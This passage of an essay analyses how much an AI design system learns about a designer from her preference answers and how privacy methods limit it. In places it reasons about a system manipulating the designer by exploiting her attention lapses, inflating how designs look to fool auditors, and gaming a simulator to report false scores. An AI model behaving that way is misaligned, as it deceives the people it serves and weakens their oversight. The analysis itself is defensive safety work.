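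*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is a conversation in which the two revisited the disagreement. Shah proposed a scale from 0 to 10 in place of a yes or no. He thought a system's position on it depends mostly on its task, and much less on whether people supply the training feedback. They agreed that feedback on results, such as whether a calculation came out right, can contain almost no information about people, while feedback on how the system reasons contains a lot, because it reflects how people judge reasoning. For a system that does physics, Shah guessed that feedback on reasoning would multiply the information about people by ten, a number he said he had made up. For one that does marketing, it might add 1%.

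Since 2019, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed to the view that a system without them would be easier to oversee. With better tools, overseers might learn to tell a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people. He saw no hope of telling apart a system that models people to help them and one that models people to manipulate them. Shah mostly accepted that a system somewhat smarter than people would fail to deceive them if it knew nothing about them. But a vastly smarter system with its own goals would seek resources, and might study people and learn very quickly.

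They were discussing STEM AI, a proposal to train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would look inside the system to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything else. Shah pointed to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as evidence that this works for some tasks. But a system whose safety depends on never reasoning about people can't help researchers align other AI systems with people, so it might speed up dangerous technology without speeding up alignment research.

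Two recent papers discuss similar systems from different starting points. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers AI agents that developers keep narrow by training them on limited data for one task, in the hope that the agents won't be capable enough for people to lose control of them, although several might collude. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) deals with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. In such a case, a developer can claim that the system is "knowledge-limited", meaning that it can neither retrieve nor deduce anything outside its approved domain. Anyone who claimed this for a system that designs suspension arms would have to consider what it can deduce from the designer's picks.

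Many researchers take the opposite view, that a system should learn what people want. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an agent must understand its user's intentions to distinguish a brilliant, unexpected solution from one that exploits a bug in a simulator. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) builds on the principle that a robot should start out uncertain about people's preferences and learn them from behavior. In the game it describes, the robot can act, do nothing or leave the decision to a person. Its best move depends on how uncertain it is about her utility and how rational she is. A system that doesn't represent anyone's wider goals can't be uncertain about them in this way, so it has one less reason to ask before acting.

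### What the answers can say about wider goals

Nobody seems to have applied the mathematics of preference elicitation to this dispute. The theorems are standard, but the inferences from them to human models in the rest of this section are original, and no published source supports them.

Let $R$ be the record of a designer's $n$ answers to yes-or-no questions, and let $G$ be anything else one might want to know about her, such as her politics, her patience or her plans for retirement. Since an answer can't carry more information than its own entropy,

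$$I(R; G) \le H(R) \le n.$$

Determining the designer's four weights to the nearest 0.05 takes at least 11 answers. The system learns at most 11 bits about her wider goals from those answers, and usually far less, because many people with different goals want the same suspension arm.

There is a second limit. If her weights are multiples of 0.05, and her answers depend on the rest of her life only through those weights, then

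$$I(R; G) \le I(R; w) \le H(w) = 10.8 \text{ bits.}$$

This is an example of the data-processing inequality, under which information can't increase as it passes through an intermediate step. The second limit stays fixed while the first rises with every question, so a system that asks her 255 questions, so that her correct answers outnumber her mistakes, still learns at most 10.8 bits about her goals.

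The second limit assumes that her mistakes are random. If she makes more of them late in the day, or after a dispute with the purchasing department, the pattern of errors contains information about her that the weights don't. So does the time she takes over each answer. Both limits are also averages, and an unusual person reveals more. If only one designer in 4,000 would put most of the weight on durability, learning that she does provides about 12 bits of information.

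In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that printed English carries about one bit per letter. At that rate, the eleven bits in the designer's weights are about as much information as two words. A short novel contains half a million bits of information, much of it about people.

Even a small number of bits can be enough to identify a designer, however. Singling out one person among the world's eight billion takes about 33 bits. Learning four weights would narrow eight billion people to about four and a half million if the possible combinations were equally common. Three such sets of weights on unrelated products would allow 5.6 billion combinations, nearly enough to identify the designer. In a firm with 200 engineers, 7.6 bits are enough.

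Somebody could identify a designer from her weights only with a list that pairs weights with names. Whether 11 bits about her are harmless therefore depends more on which records the system can search than on the bits themselves.

### The same weights in two systems

Suppose a system trained on simulations of metal parts learns that the designer's weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. It treats the weights as a direction in four-dimensional space and uses them to rank arms. It has no concept of an employer, a salary or a warranty.

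The other system has a lot of information about the car industry, including, say, that nine in ten designers at a budget carmaker give cost more weight than durability, compared with two in ten at a truck maker. If it started with equal odds for the two employers, learning that a designer gives cost more weight would raise its probability that she works at the budget carmaker to 82%. On average, learning which objective a designer weights more would provide 0.4 bits of information about where she works. The system could then guess how her managers set her bonus and what kind of sales pitch would work on her.

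Both systems receive the same information. The mutual information between the weights and the rest of her life depends on how the two vary together across people, and only the second system represents that relationship. The first system still holds the information in its stored weights, where a person or a later system with the missing knowledge can use it.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) explains why the background knowledge is so useful. Human values are rationally structured, so an observer who can model people's beliefs and desires from their actions can infer some of their values from others. Somebody may value smoking only because he wrongly believes that it barely affects his health. Similarly, the designer may give durability a weight of 0.1 because she believes that garages replace these arms every few years anyway. The weight alone doesn't show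 whether she is indifferent to broken arms or misinformed about garages. A system with a theory of mind can weigh these two explanations, which a system without one would have no reason to consider.

In the conversation that Bensinger published, Garrabrant had a related reason for not wanting mutual information to be the measure of whether a system models people. Donald Hobson, an audience member, suggested that something like mutual information *conditional on physics* and other background facts would come closer. For example, a system that has learned that roads are rough can predict that designers want strong arms, but this isn't a fact about designers in any worrying sense. A designer's trade-off weights still count by Hobson's standard, because physics determines which arms are on the Pareto front but not which one she wants.

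### What the system knows before the first answer

A system that asks about low cost, low mass, strength and durability already has a list of four things that somebody cares about. If its simulator can calculate 40 quantities, and every set of four is equally likely to be the objectives, the list carries 16.5 bits, more than the weights do. The scales add to this, since a cost scale that runs from $20 to $60 shows roughly what the firm expects to pay.

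This hardly matters for a suspension arm. But the six objectives in the brachytherapy study describe a tumor and the surrounding organs that doctors want to spare. Those objectives give a system important information about what harms people before anyone answers a question.

The system also needs an account of how people make mistakes. The *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* says that to learn a person's true utility function by interacting with her, a system must include that function among those it considers at the start and have a correct model of how her behavior reflects her utility. That model is a psychological one, and nobody knows exactly how people fall short of their goals. Filan (2020), introducing a podcast interview with Shah, describes Shah's attempt to learn people's shortcomings and goals at the same time.

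The simplest error models contain almost no psychology. A constant error rate is one number, and so is the $\beta$ of the logistic model. Xing's model of limited attention contains more, because it gives each pair of designs its own chance of going unnoticed. With a richer model, a system can find the weights from fewer or messier answers, but it does so by recording what the person tends to overlook, which is what Kumar and Garrabrant would least like it to know.

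### Answers that add up

A system learns little from any single session, but a designer may use the same tool for years. Answers about one arm can't reveal more information than its weights contain, but each new product has its own weights. If the designer also chooses wheels, seats and brake discs, each with four objectives of its own, the system could learn up to 216 bits from twenty products.

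A designer's choices for different products won't be independent. If she puts a high weight on cost every time, each new product gives the system less new information about her weights. But the system has then found something that holds across products, such as thrift or a strict budget, which is closer to a fact about her than any one weight is.

By comparing many users, the system might find that designers who care little about mass usually care little about durability too. It could then guess a new user's other preferences after a few answers. Statisticians routinely make this kind of inference, and it lets the system ask fewer questions. The system also learns something about how people's preferences are related, even though it started with no knowledge of people and has seen only their choices.

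In the study of chemists at Novartis, a network trained on only about 5,000 answers predicted choices on new pairs much better than chance. Those answers carry at most about 5,000 bits, which by Shannon's estimate is the information in two or three pages of print. The network was given no description of chemists, but it is still a human model, though a very narrow one that covers only what chemists like.

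### Outcomes and appearances

The designer of the suspension arm compared lists of measured scores, while the chemists looked at whole molecules. This difference is important to Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about audits.

When people judge a design by looking at it, their verdict is roughly its real utility plus an error that depends on how it looks. A system that learns from these verdicts learns the sum of the two. Suppose real utilities and errors are independent and normally distributed across candidates, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.05. If the system picks the candidate with the highest expected verdict out of 1,000, the winner will on average look 0.36 better than a typical candidate, and 0.07 of that will be error. An auditor who makes the same errors as the people who trained the system will also see the full 0.36. If the system can also choose the pictures and write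 the supporting arguments, it can increase the error without improving the design.

A utility function that weights measured outcomes doesn't reward appearances. Its inputs are cost, mass, strength and durability, and a flattering picture of the arm changes none of them. The system may still exploit a fault in the simulator, rather than in a person's judgment, and report a strength that the real arm doesn't have. An engineer can detect this by breaking an arm on a test rig.

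So when the system has learned only weights, an audit of a design has two parts. The first checks whether the trade-off suits the designer. Her approval is weak evidence that it does, because the system learned the trade-off from her. The second checks whether the scores are true, and the weights don't help the system deceive her about that.

A designer can miss an error in her learned utility if it comes from information she never looks at. If she never opens the page that shows durability, her picks suggest a durability weight of zero, and the system sacrifices durability for small gains elsewhere. She doesn't open the page when she audits the result either, so she approves a fragile arm. A colleague who opens the page would catch the problem, so the remedy is for someone other than the person who trained the system to audit the result.

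### Bugs, threats and manipulation

A bug that reverses the sign of the weights makes the system recommend the most expensive, heaviest and weakest arm. This would be embarrassing, but the first test would reveal it. The same bug in the brachytherapy planner would favor plans that spare the tumor and irradiate the bladder. The harm comes almost entirely from the objectives, which describe what matters to a patient's body, rather than from the weights, so developers who worry about bugs should check the list of objectives first.

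Threats, in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense, require that someone can gain by working on the values a system holds. A mild commercial version could realistically happen with design weights. If the weights are 0.3 on mass and 0.4 on cost, and the cost scale spans $40, the designer would pay up to $3 more for an arm whose mass score is 0.1 higher. A supplier who obtained the weights could raise the price by nearly that much.

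Manipulation takes more than weights. Suppose a system knows the designer's weights exactly, knows that her mistakes follow the logistic model with $\beta = 20$, and wants her to choose badly between two honestly described arms. If the arms are far apart in utility, she rarely picks the worse one. If they are close, picking it costs her little. Her expected loss is

$$\frac{\Delta}{1 + e^{20\Delta}},$$

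where $\Delta$ is the difference in utility. It is largest at a difference of 0.064, where she errs 22% of the time and loses 0.014 on average. A system that knows only her trade-offs and her general reliability can't do much harm by choosing which pair to show her. It could of course hide the good arms altogether, but it doesn't need to know anything about her to do that.

Xing's attention model has no such ceiling. If the designer pays no attention to a pair, she chooses at random or out of habit, however much is at stake. A system that has learned where her attention fails could put the losses there. This is the strongest reason to keep the error model crude, even if the system then has to ask more questions.

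As for models that suffer or contain agents, four numbers don't simulate anybody.

### Whether the leak is the start of a human model

I think the leak is negligible when one designer compares measured scores, partly because her answers carry little information and partly because that information enters by one known route and is stored in four weights that anyone can read. Garrabrant wanted a clear line between thinking about physics and thinking about people, and in such a system the line separates the weights from everything else. The designer's answers are feedback on results, the kind that he and Shah agreed could reveal little about people.

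The loss Shah describes from doing without human models is also small here, because choosing the right design from a thousand takes at most 10 bits of information about what the designer wants. His argument applies fully to a general assistant, which has to know thousands of things about its user to be useful.

The opposite case depends on how capable the system is and what its developers train it to do. A system that has only seen simulations may learn from the first few answers that somebody outside them has preferences and makes mistakes. This is a modest number of bits, but it would greatly change the system's picture of the world. In the conversation Bensinger published, one participant suggested that an AI that reasons about agents in general might manipulate whoever runs it without knowing that they are human. Garrabrant agreed that general reasoning about agents is already scary,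 though less so than reasoning about people.

Training can push in the same direction. A system rewarded for recommending good arms has little use for anything beyond the weights. If developers train it on the same answers but reward it for predicting which arm the designer will pick, the weights stop being enough after a few dozen answers. Most of what is left to predict is then her mistakes, so the system improves by learning about the designer herself, including when she is tired, what she overlooks and how the order of the options sways her.

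The task itself can determine whether a learned design utility tells a system about people. An engineer can measure the objectives for a suspension arm without asking anyone's opinion, but the objectives for an advertisement or the look of a car's front end are other people's reactions. A designer who trades off those reactions relies on her own theory of what the public likes, so a system that learns her utility function learns a version of that theory, even if it asks her only a few questions.

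## Limiting what the choices reveal

A firm can use a capable design system and still control how much the system learns about the people who choose the designs. The designer can keep her choice to herself, or a simple device can scramble it before it reaches the system. Every such measure requires extra resources, usually computation or the designer's time.

### Picking in private

The system can compute the Pareto front, give the designer the list and stop. She picks an arm without telling the system, so it gains no information about her. With five arms, this has almost no drawback.

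Larger fronts require more computation because, without information about the designer's preferences, the system can't concentrate on the designs she would like. A list that includes the best design for every set of weights, in steps of 0.05, needs up to 1,771 designs for four objectives and about ten million for ten. Many sets of weights share a best design, so the list is usually shorter. But if each design took one evaluation, at the 20 minutes Lepird needed, 1,771 designs would take 25 days and ten million would take about 380 years.

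With such a list for four objectives, the designer loses at most 0.1 in utility, because her true weights differ from the nearest combination on the list by at most 0.1 in total and two designs differ by at most 1 on any objective. On most fronts she would lose far less, because neighboring designs are similar.

Looking at 1,771 designs for ten seconds each would take the designer about five hours. She can shorten this with a spreadsheet, for example by hiding every arm that costs more than $35 and sorting the rest by mass. Her filter and sort order then reflect some of her trade-offs, but the spreadsheet can't use that information.

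The designer can also reveal a few bits to reduce computation. Suppose the system first finds the best designs for weights in steps of 0.25, which gives 35 combinations. She picks the design she likes best, and the system then computes designs for the finer combinations around it, on average about 50 of 1,771. The system computes about 85 designs in total, and her choice reveals at most 5.1 bits.

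*An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (2025) uses a similar display to learn as much as possible. It shows a decision-maker whole hypothetical fronts, here between the privacy and accuracy of a data analysis, and asks for her favorite point on each, because a pick from a whole front should be more informative than a pairwise comparison. The system learns nothing from the same display if her pick never gets back to it. But if the firm lists arm E in a catalog that the system later reads, the system gains the same four bits as if she had reported her pick.

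### Scoring in a separate component

Another option is to keep the weights in a small program that scores designs sent by the search engine. *Private Outsourced Bayesian Optimization* (2020) describes a similar division between companies. A real estate agency wants to find the cheapest properties in a city but can't disclose its customers' details, and the AI consultancy that runs the search won't share its algorithm.

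The division also suits Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They want people, or systems without human models, to translate useful tasks into well-specified tasks that don't depend on people. A program that multiplies four scores by four weights and adds the results contains very little information about a person.

The arrangement fails if the program sends numerical scores back. Suppose the search engine knows the outcome vectors of arms A, B and C, as it must if it ran the simulations. The program returns 0.61, 0.57 and 0.56. Because the weights sum to one, the engine can replace $w_4$ with $1 - w_1 - w_2 - w_3$, which gives

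$$\begin{aligned} 0.5w_1 + 0.3w_2 + 0.1w_3 &= 0.31,\\ -0.4w_1 - 0.3w_2 + 0.1w_3 &= -0.23,\\ 0.4w_1 - 0.2w_2 - 0.2w_3 &= 0.06. \end{aligned}$$

The only solution is 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, which leaves 0.1 for durability. Three scores therefore determine the weights exactly, whereas 15 comparisons gave them only to within about 0.03. If the engine can submit invented designs, it can get the cost weight from a single score, by submitting a design rated 1 on low cost and 0 on everything else.

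The engine can learn the weights without being designed to. Many optimizers fit a model to the scores they receive, and when the scores are weighted sums, a good linear fit recovers the weights. Rounding scores to two decimals doesn't help much, since each can still carry up to 6.7 bits. A more complicated utility takes longer to extract, but a full Choquet integral over four objectives has only 14 free parameters, so 14 suitable scores are enough.

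The firm can fix this by restricting the reply. For each batch of 100 designs, the program might return only the name of the best one, which carries at most 6.6 bits, or only whether any design beats the best so far, which carries one bit. It could also return nothing and show the winner to the designer. This last option is private picking done by a program, so she doesn't have to view 1,771 designs, although the engine still has to compute them.

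The small program can also ask the designer the questions, because the halving algorithm of Ge and colleagues needs only simple arithmetic. The program can learn her weights from about 15 comparisons of hypothetical arms without involving the search engine.

### Fixing the questions in advance

If the capable system has to see the answers, the firm can still fix the list of questions before the designer answers any of them. A colleague can inspect the list, and the system can't steer later questions toward, say, the kinds of pairs the designer makes mistakes on.

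A fixed list of questions also keeps the record of what the system asked from revealing anything about the designer, because every designer gets the same list. With the halving algorithm, each question depends on the earlier answers, so the record reveals them. If the second question is whether her cost weight is above 0.25, she must have said that it was below 0.5. Much of the research on private preferences treats the options as public and protects only the answers. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) protects the options too, because they may themselves be sensitive.

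To narrow one weight to a range 1/32 of the scale wide, a fixed list needs a question for each of the 31 boundaries between ranges, while halving needs five questions. For three weights, that is 93 questions instead of 15. If the designer answers all 93 without error, the system learns as much about her weights as it would from halving. If the firm allows only 15 fixed questions, five for each weight, the system can place each weight only within a sixth of the scale, and it learns at most 7.8 bits.

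Ge and colleagues' proof that passive learning can fail doesn't apply to a well-designed list of questions, because it assumes a source that supplies only uninformative pairs. If the designer's errors follow the logistic model, choosing each question after seeing the last answer reduces the number of questions needed by only a constant factor compared with a fixed list.

### Randomizing the answers

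The firm can also limit what each answer reveals by adding random errors. In *randomized response*, which Stanley Warner proposed for surveys in 1965, a random device sometimes reverses an answer before anyone sees it. For example, the designer could toss two coins after each comparison and report the opposite of her real preference if both land heads. The system then receives a false answer a quarter of the time and can't identify which answers are false.

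*Differential privacy* measures this protection by how much one person's answer can change the probability of anything an observer sees. In the *local* version, the noise goes in before the answer leaves the person. A scheme satisfies it at level $\varepsilon$ if, for any two true answers $y$ and $y'$ and any report $z$,

$$P(z \mid y) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(z \mid y').$$

With two coins, a report of "A" has probability 0.75 if she prefers A and 0.25 if she prefers B. The ratio is 3, so $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, or about 1.1. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) gives the general rule, in which the device passes on the true answer with probability $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$.

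Reversing a quarter of the answers at random limits each comparison to at most 0.19 bits on average. It also limits what the system can learn from an unusual answer. If only one designer in 4,000 would answer a certain question a certain way, an honest report of that answer would carry 12 bits. After randomizing, no report can make any fact about the designer more than three times as probable as before, so it carries at most 1.6 bits.

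This requires the designer to answer more questions. The table gives the fewest answers that could determine four weights in steps of 0.05, assuming she makes no errors of her own.

| Answers reversed | $\varepsilon$ | Most bits per comparison | Fewest answers | Answers needed for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 1 | 11 | 1× |
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.53 | 21 | 1.6× |
| 25% | 1.10 | 0.19 | 58 | 4× |
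| 40% | 0.41 | 0.03 | 372 | 25× |

The last column uses a result that Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, prove for chatbots trained on people's preferences. If the device reports the true answer with probability $\alpha$, then $n$ randomized answers are about as informative as $(2\alpha - 1)^2 n$ ordinary ones. When a quarter of the answers are reversed, $\alpha = 3/4$ and this is $n/4$. Chowdhury and colleagues reach the same figure, because the error in their estimate of the weights grows by a factor of $(e^\varepsilon+1)/(e^\varepsilon-1)$, which is 2 at $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, and halving this error takes four times as much data. They also prove that no locally private method can do better by more than constant factors.

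The designer's own mistakes add to the noise. If she already errs 10% of the time, reversing a quarter of her answers makes 30% of the reports wrong, and the minimum number of answers rises from 21 to 91.

Randomizing a designer's answers nearly removes the advantage of picking from several designs over comparing two. Chowdhury and colleagues randomize a pick among $K$ designs by reporting the true choice with probability $e^\varepsilon/(e^\varepsilon + K - 1)$ and each other design with probability $1/(e^\varepsilon + K - 1)$. At $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, a pick among five designs is reported correctly 43% of the time and carries at most 0.19 bits, the same as a randomized comparison. Without noise, the pick could carry 2.32 bits.

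The system also has to know how often answers are reversed. If 25% are, a designer who chooses E over A 90% of the time will be reported as choosing E only 70% of the time, which makes her look careless. A system that knows the reversal rate can subtract 0.25 from 0.70 and divide by 0.5 to recover the 90%. The correction is harder in more complicated training. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue that reversing answers biases a common method of training chatbots on preferences. They instead randomly rescale each example's effect on the training so that its average effect is the same as without noise.

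Their method relies on the fact that reversing an answer, with the rest of the comparison unchanged, changes the model update only along one line. This also holds for design weights. When the designer compares A and B, a standard logistic fit can move the weights only along the difference between the arms, (0.4, 0.1, −0.5, −0.5). Noise in any other direction would make the estimate worse without hiding anything.

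### One designer, many answers

These guarantees protect single answers, but a system that learns a designer's weights combines many answers from one person. Jiang and colleagues prove that the limits on leakage add up when a private method runs repeatedly on the same data. Applying the same reasoning to 58 answers that all reflect one set of weights would give a total $\varepsilon$ of 64. The odds of a fact about the designer could then change by a factor of up to $e^{64}$, which is practically no protection.

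Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, study what happens if all of one person's answers share a single privacy limit $\varepsilon$, so that each of $m$ answers gets only $\varepsilon/m$. If 15 answers share a total of $\ln 3$, the device must reverse each one 48% of the time, and together they carry less than 0.015 bits. One answer with the full $\ln 3$ would carry up to 0.19 bits. Asking more questions under the same total limit therefore makes the estimate worse.

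Zhang and colleagues avoid this by leaving the answers unreversed, averaging each person's influence on the training, and adding noise to the combined result. In their theory, more answers per person then reduce the error, but the method protects each person by combining their influence with that of many others, which isn't possible for a designer working alone. Differential privacy can conceal her answer to one question, but it can't conceal her weights from a system designed to learn them.

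The noise adds less error if a trusted collector sees the real answers and adds noise only once, to the function it minimizes to estimate the weights. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the extra error then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$. In a design office, the small scoring program could be the collector and pass slightly noisy weights to the search engine. These weights would roughly describe the designer's preferences without reliably revealing her answer to any particular question. Chowdhury and colleagues' simulations used 1,000 to 10,000 synthetic answers, though, whereas the chemists at Novartis gave about 150 each.

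*DP-Dueling* (Saha and Asi, 2024) shows that privacy can eventually account for almost none of the regret of a system that chooses its comparisons as it learns. For options described by $d$ numbers, privacy adds a term of order $d^6/\varepsilon$ to the regret, while the rest grows as $d\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ comparisons. With four objectives ($d = 4$) and $\varepsilon = 1$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the privacy term is larger until about a million comparisons.

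### Caps, cleared memory and unlabeled objectives

The simplest limit is a cap on the number of answers. Eight comparisons can't give the system more than eight bits, however capable it is. Eight bits are almost enough to determine four weights in steps of 0.1. The cap has to cover every channel, including any comments she makes and the time she takes over each answer. By Shannon's estimate of one bit per letter, a remark such as "too heavy for this car" carries about 20 bits, more than all 15 comparisons can.

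Clearing the system's memory after each project prevents information about a designer's weights from accumulating. A designer who works on twenty products could reveal up to 216 bits about her weights without clearing, but a system that is cleared never holds more than 10.8 bits at once. She then has to answer the same kinds of questions for each product. Clearing doesn't work if the developers keep the logs and later train the system on them.

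Removing the labels from the objectives withholds some of the information the system would otherwise have before the designer's first answer. The part that learns the weights can work with "objective 1" and "objective 2" on scales from 0 to 1, while the designer's screen shows dollars and kilograms. The simulator still has to model bending metal, so this works best when a separate program does the scoring. Even then, the pattern of trade-offs may reveal the objectives, because mass and strength conflict in a way an engineer would recognize.

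### The minimum a useful system must learn

When the designer picks privately, the system never learns which design is best for her. To recommend her favorite itself, the system needs information about how she ranks the designs. If $n$ designs are equally likely to be her favorite, it needs at least $\log_2 n$ bits to always be correct. For a thousand designs, this is about 10 bits, and a system that may be wrong one time in ten still needs about 8.5. If her answers are noisy, she must answer more questions to provide those bits. The recommendation becomes unreliable if the information is capped below the minimum.

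Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, study how to divide goods among people who each know only their own preferences. They prove that any exchange of messages that finds the most valuable division must also reveal supporting prices, at which everyone is content with their share. This holds even if everyone is honest. With 30 different items and two people, there can be more than a billion of these prices, one for each possible bundle.

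Their theorem needs at least two people, so applying it to one designer goes beyond what they prove. For her, the counterpart of a supporting price is an exchange rate between objectives. Learning that E is her best arm narrows her weights to the sets that make E best, which are about 6% of the possible sets, or roughly 100 of the 1,771 combinations. On a smooth front such as the quarter circle, only one set of weights makes a given point best, so finding her exact favorite reveals her exact exchange rate at that point. If her utility isn't a weighted sum, it doesn't reveal her rates elsewhere.

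Segal (2007), in *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets*, shows that for many rules of collective choice, the least informative way to verify an outcome is to confirm that it is best for each person within some set of options. For a single designer, that set is the list of arms, and she only has to reveal that E is her favorite. In principle, she need not reveal anything else, including the order of the other arms or which of the 100 combinations is hers.

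*Approximate Privacy* (Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Schapira, 2009) measures the avoidable part of what a procedure reveals. In its example, two people bid for a headset in whole dollars from 0 to 7, and the higher bidder pays the lower bid. If the bids are \$3 and \$6, the auctioneer has to learn that the second bidder wins and that the price is \$3. Sealed bids also reveal the \$6, which the auctioneer might use to set a minimum price of \$5 next time. The measure compares the number of possible bid pairs that fit the result with the number that fit everything the auctioneer learned from the procedure. By the same measure, a system that learns the designer's weights to the nearest 0.05 just to recommend E unnecessarily narrows about 100 possibilities to one.

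How much the designer's choices reveal depends on how the system presents the options. Suppose she likes E best and A second. If the system starts with A and compares B, C, D and E in turn with the winner so far, her choices reveal both facts. If she looks at all five and reports only E, her report reveals nothing about the order of the rest. *Contextually Private Mechanisms* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2021) studies which collective choices can be made with yes-or-no questions that reveal only what the outcome requires. This is possible when people take turns choosing, but not in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. One designer choosing from a list is the simplest case of taking turns.

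With a thousand designs, the system can ask which half of the list contains the designer's favorite, then which half of that half, and so on. Ten answers identify the favorite and reveal nothing else about her preferences. But she has to find her favorite before she can answer, which is the work she wanted the system to do.

The designer can lower the minimum number of bits her choices must reveal by accepting a design that is nearly as good as her favorite. If about ten of the thousand designs would satisfy her, the system needs 6.6 bits instead of 10. Nisan and Segal find much larger reductions for identical goods. Finding an exactly optimal division of $L$ units requires communicating $L$ numbers, while the bits needed for a nearly optimal one grow only with the logarithm of $L$. For goods that differ in arbitrary ways, they prove that accepting a good approximation doesn't generally avoid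 an enormous exchange of information.
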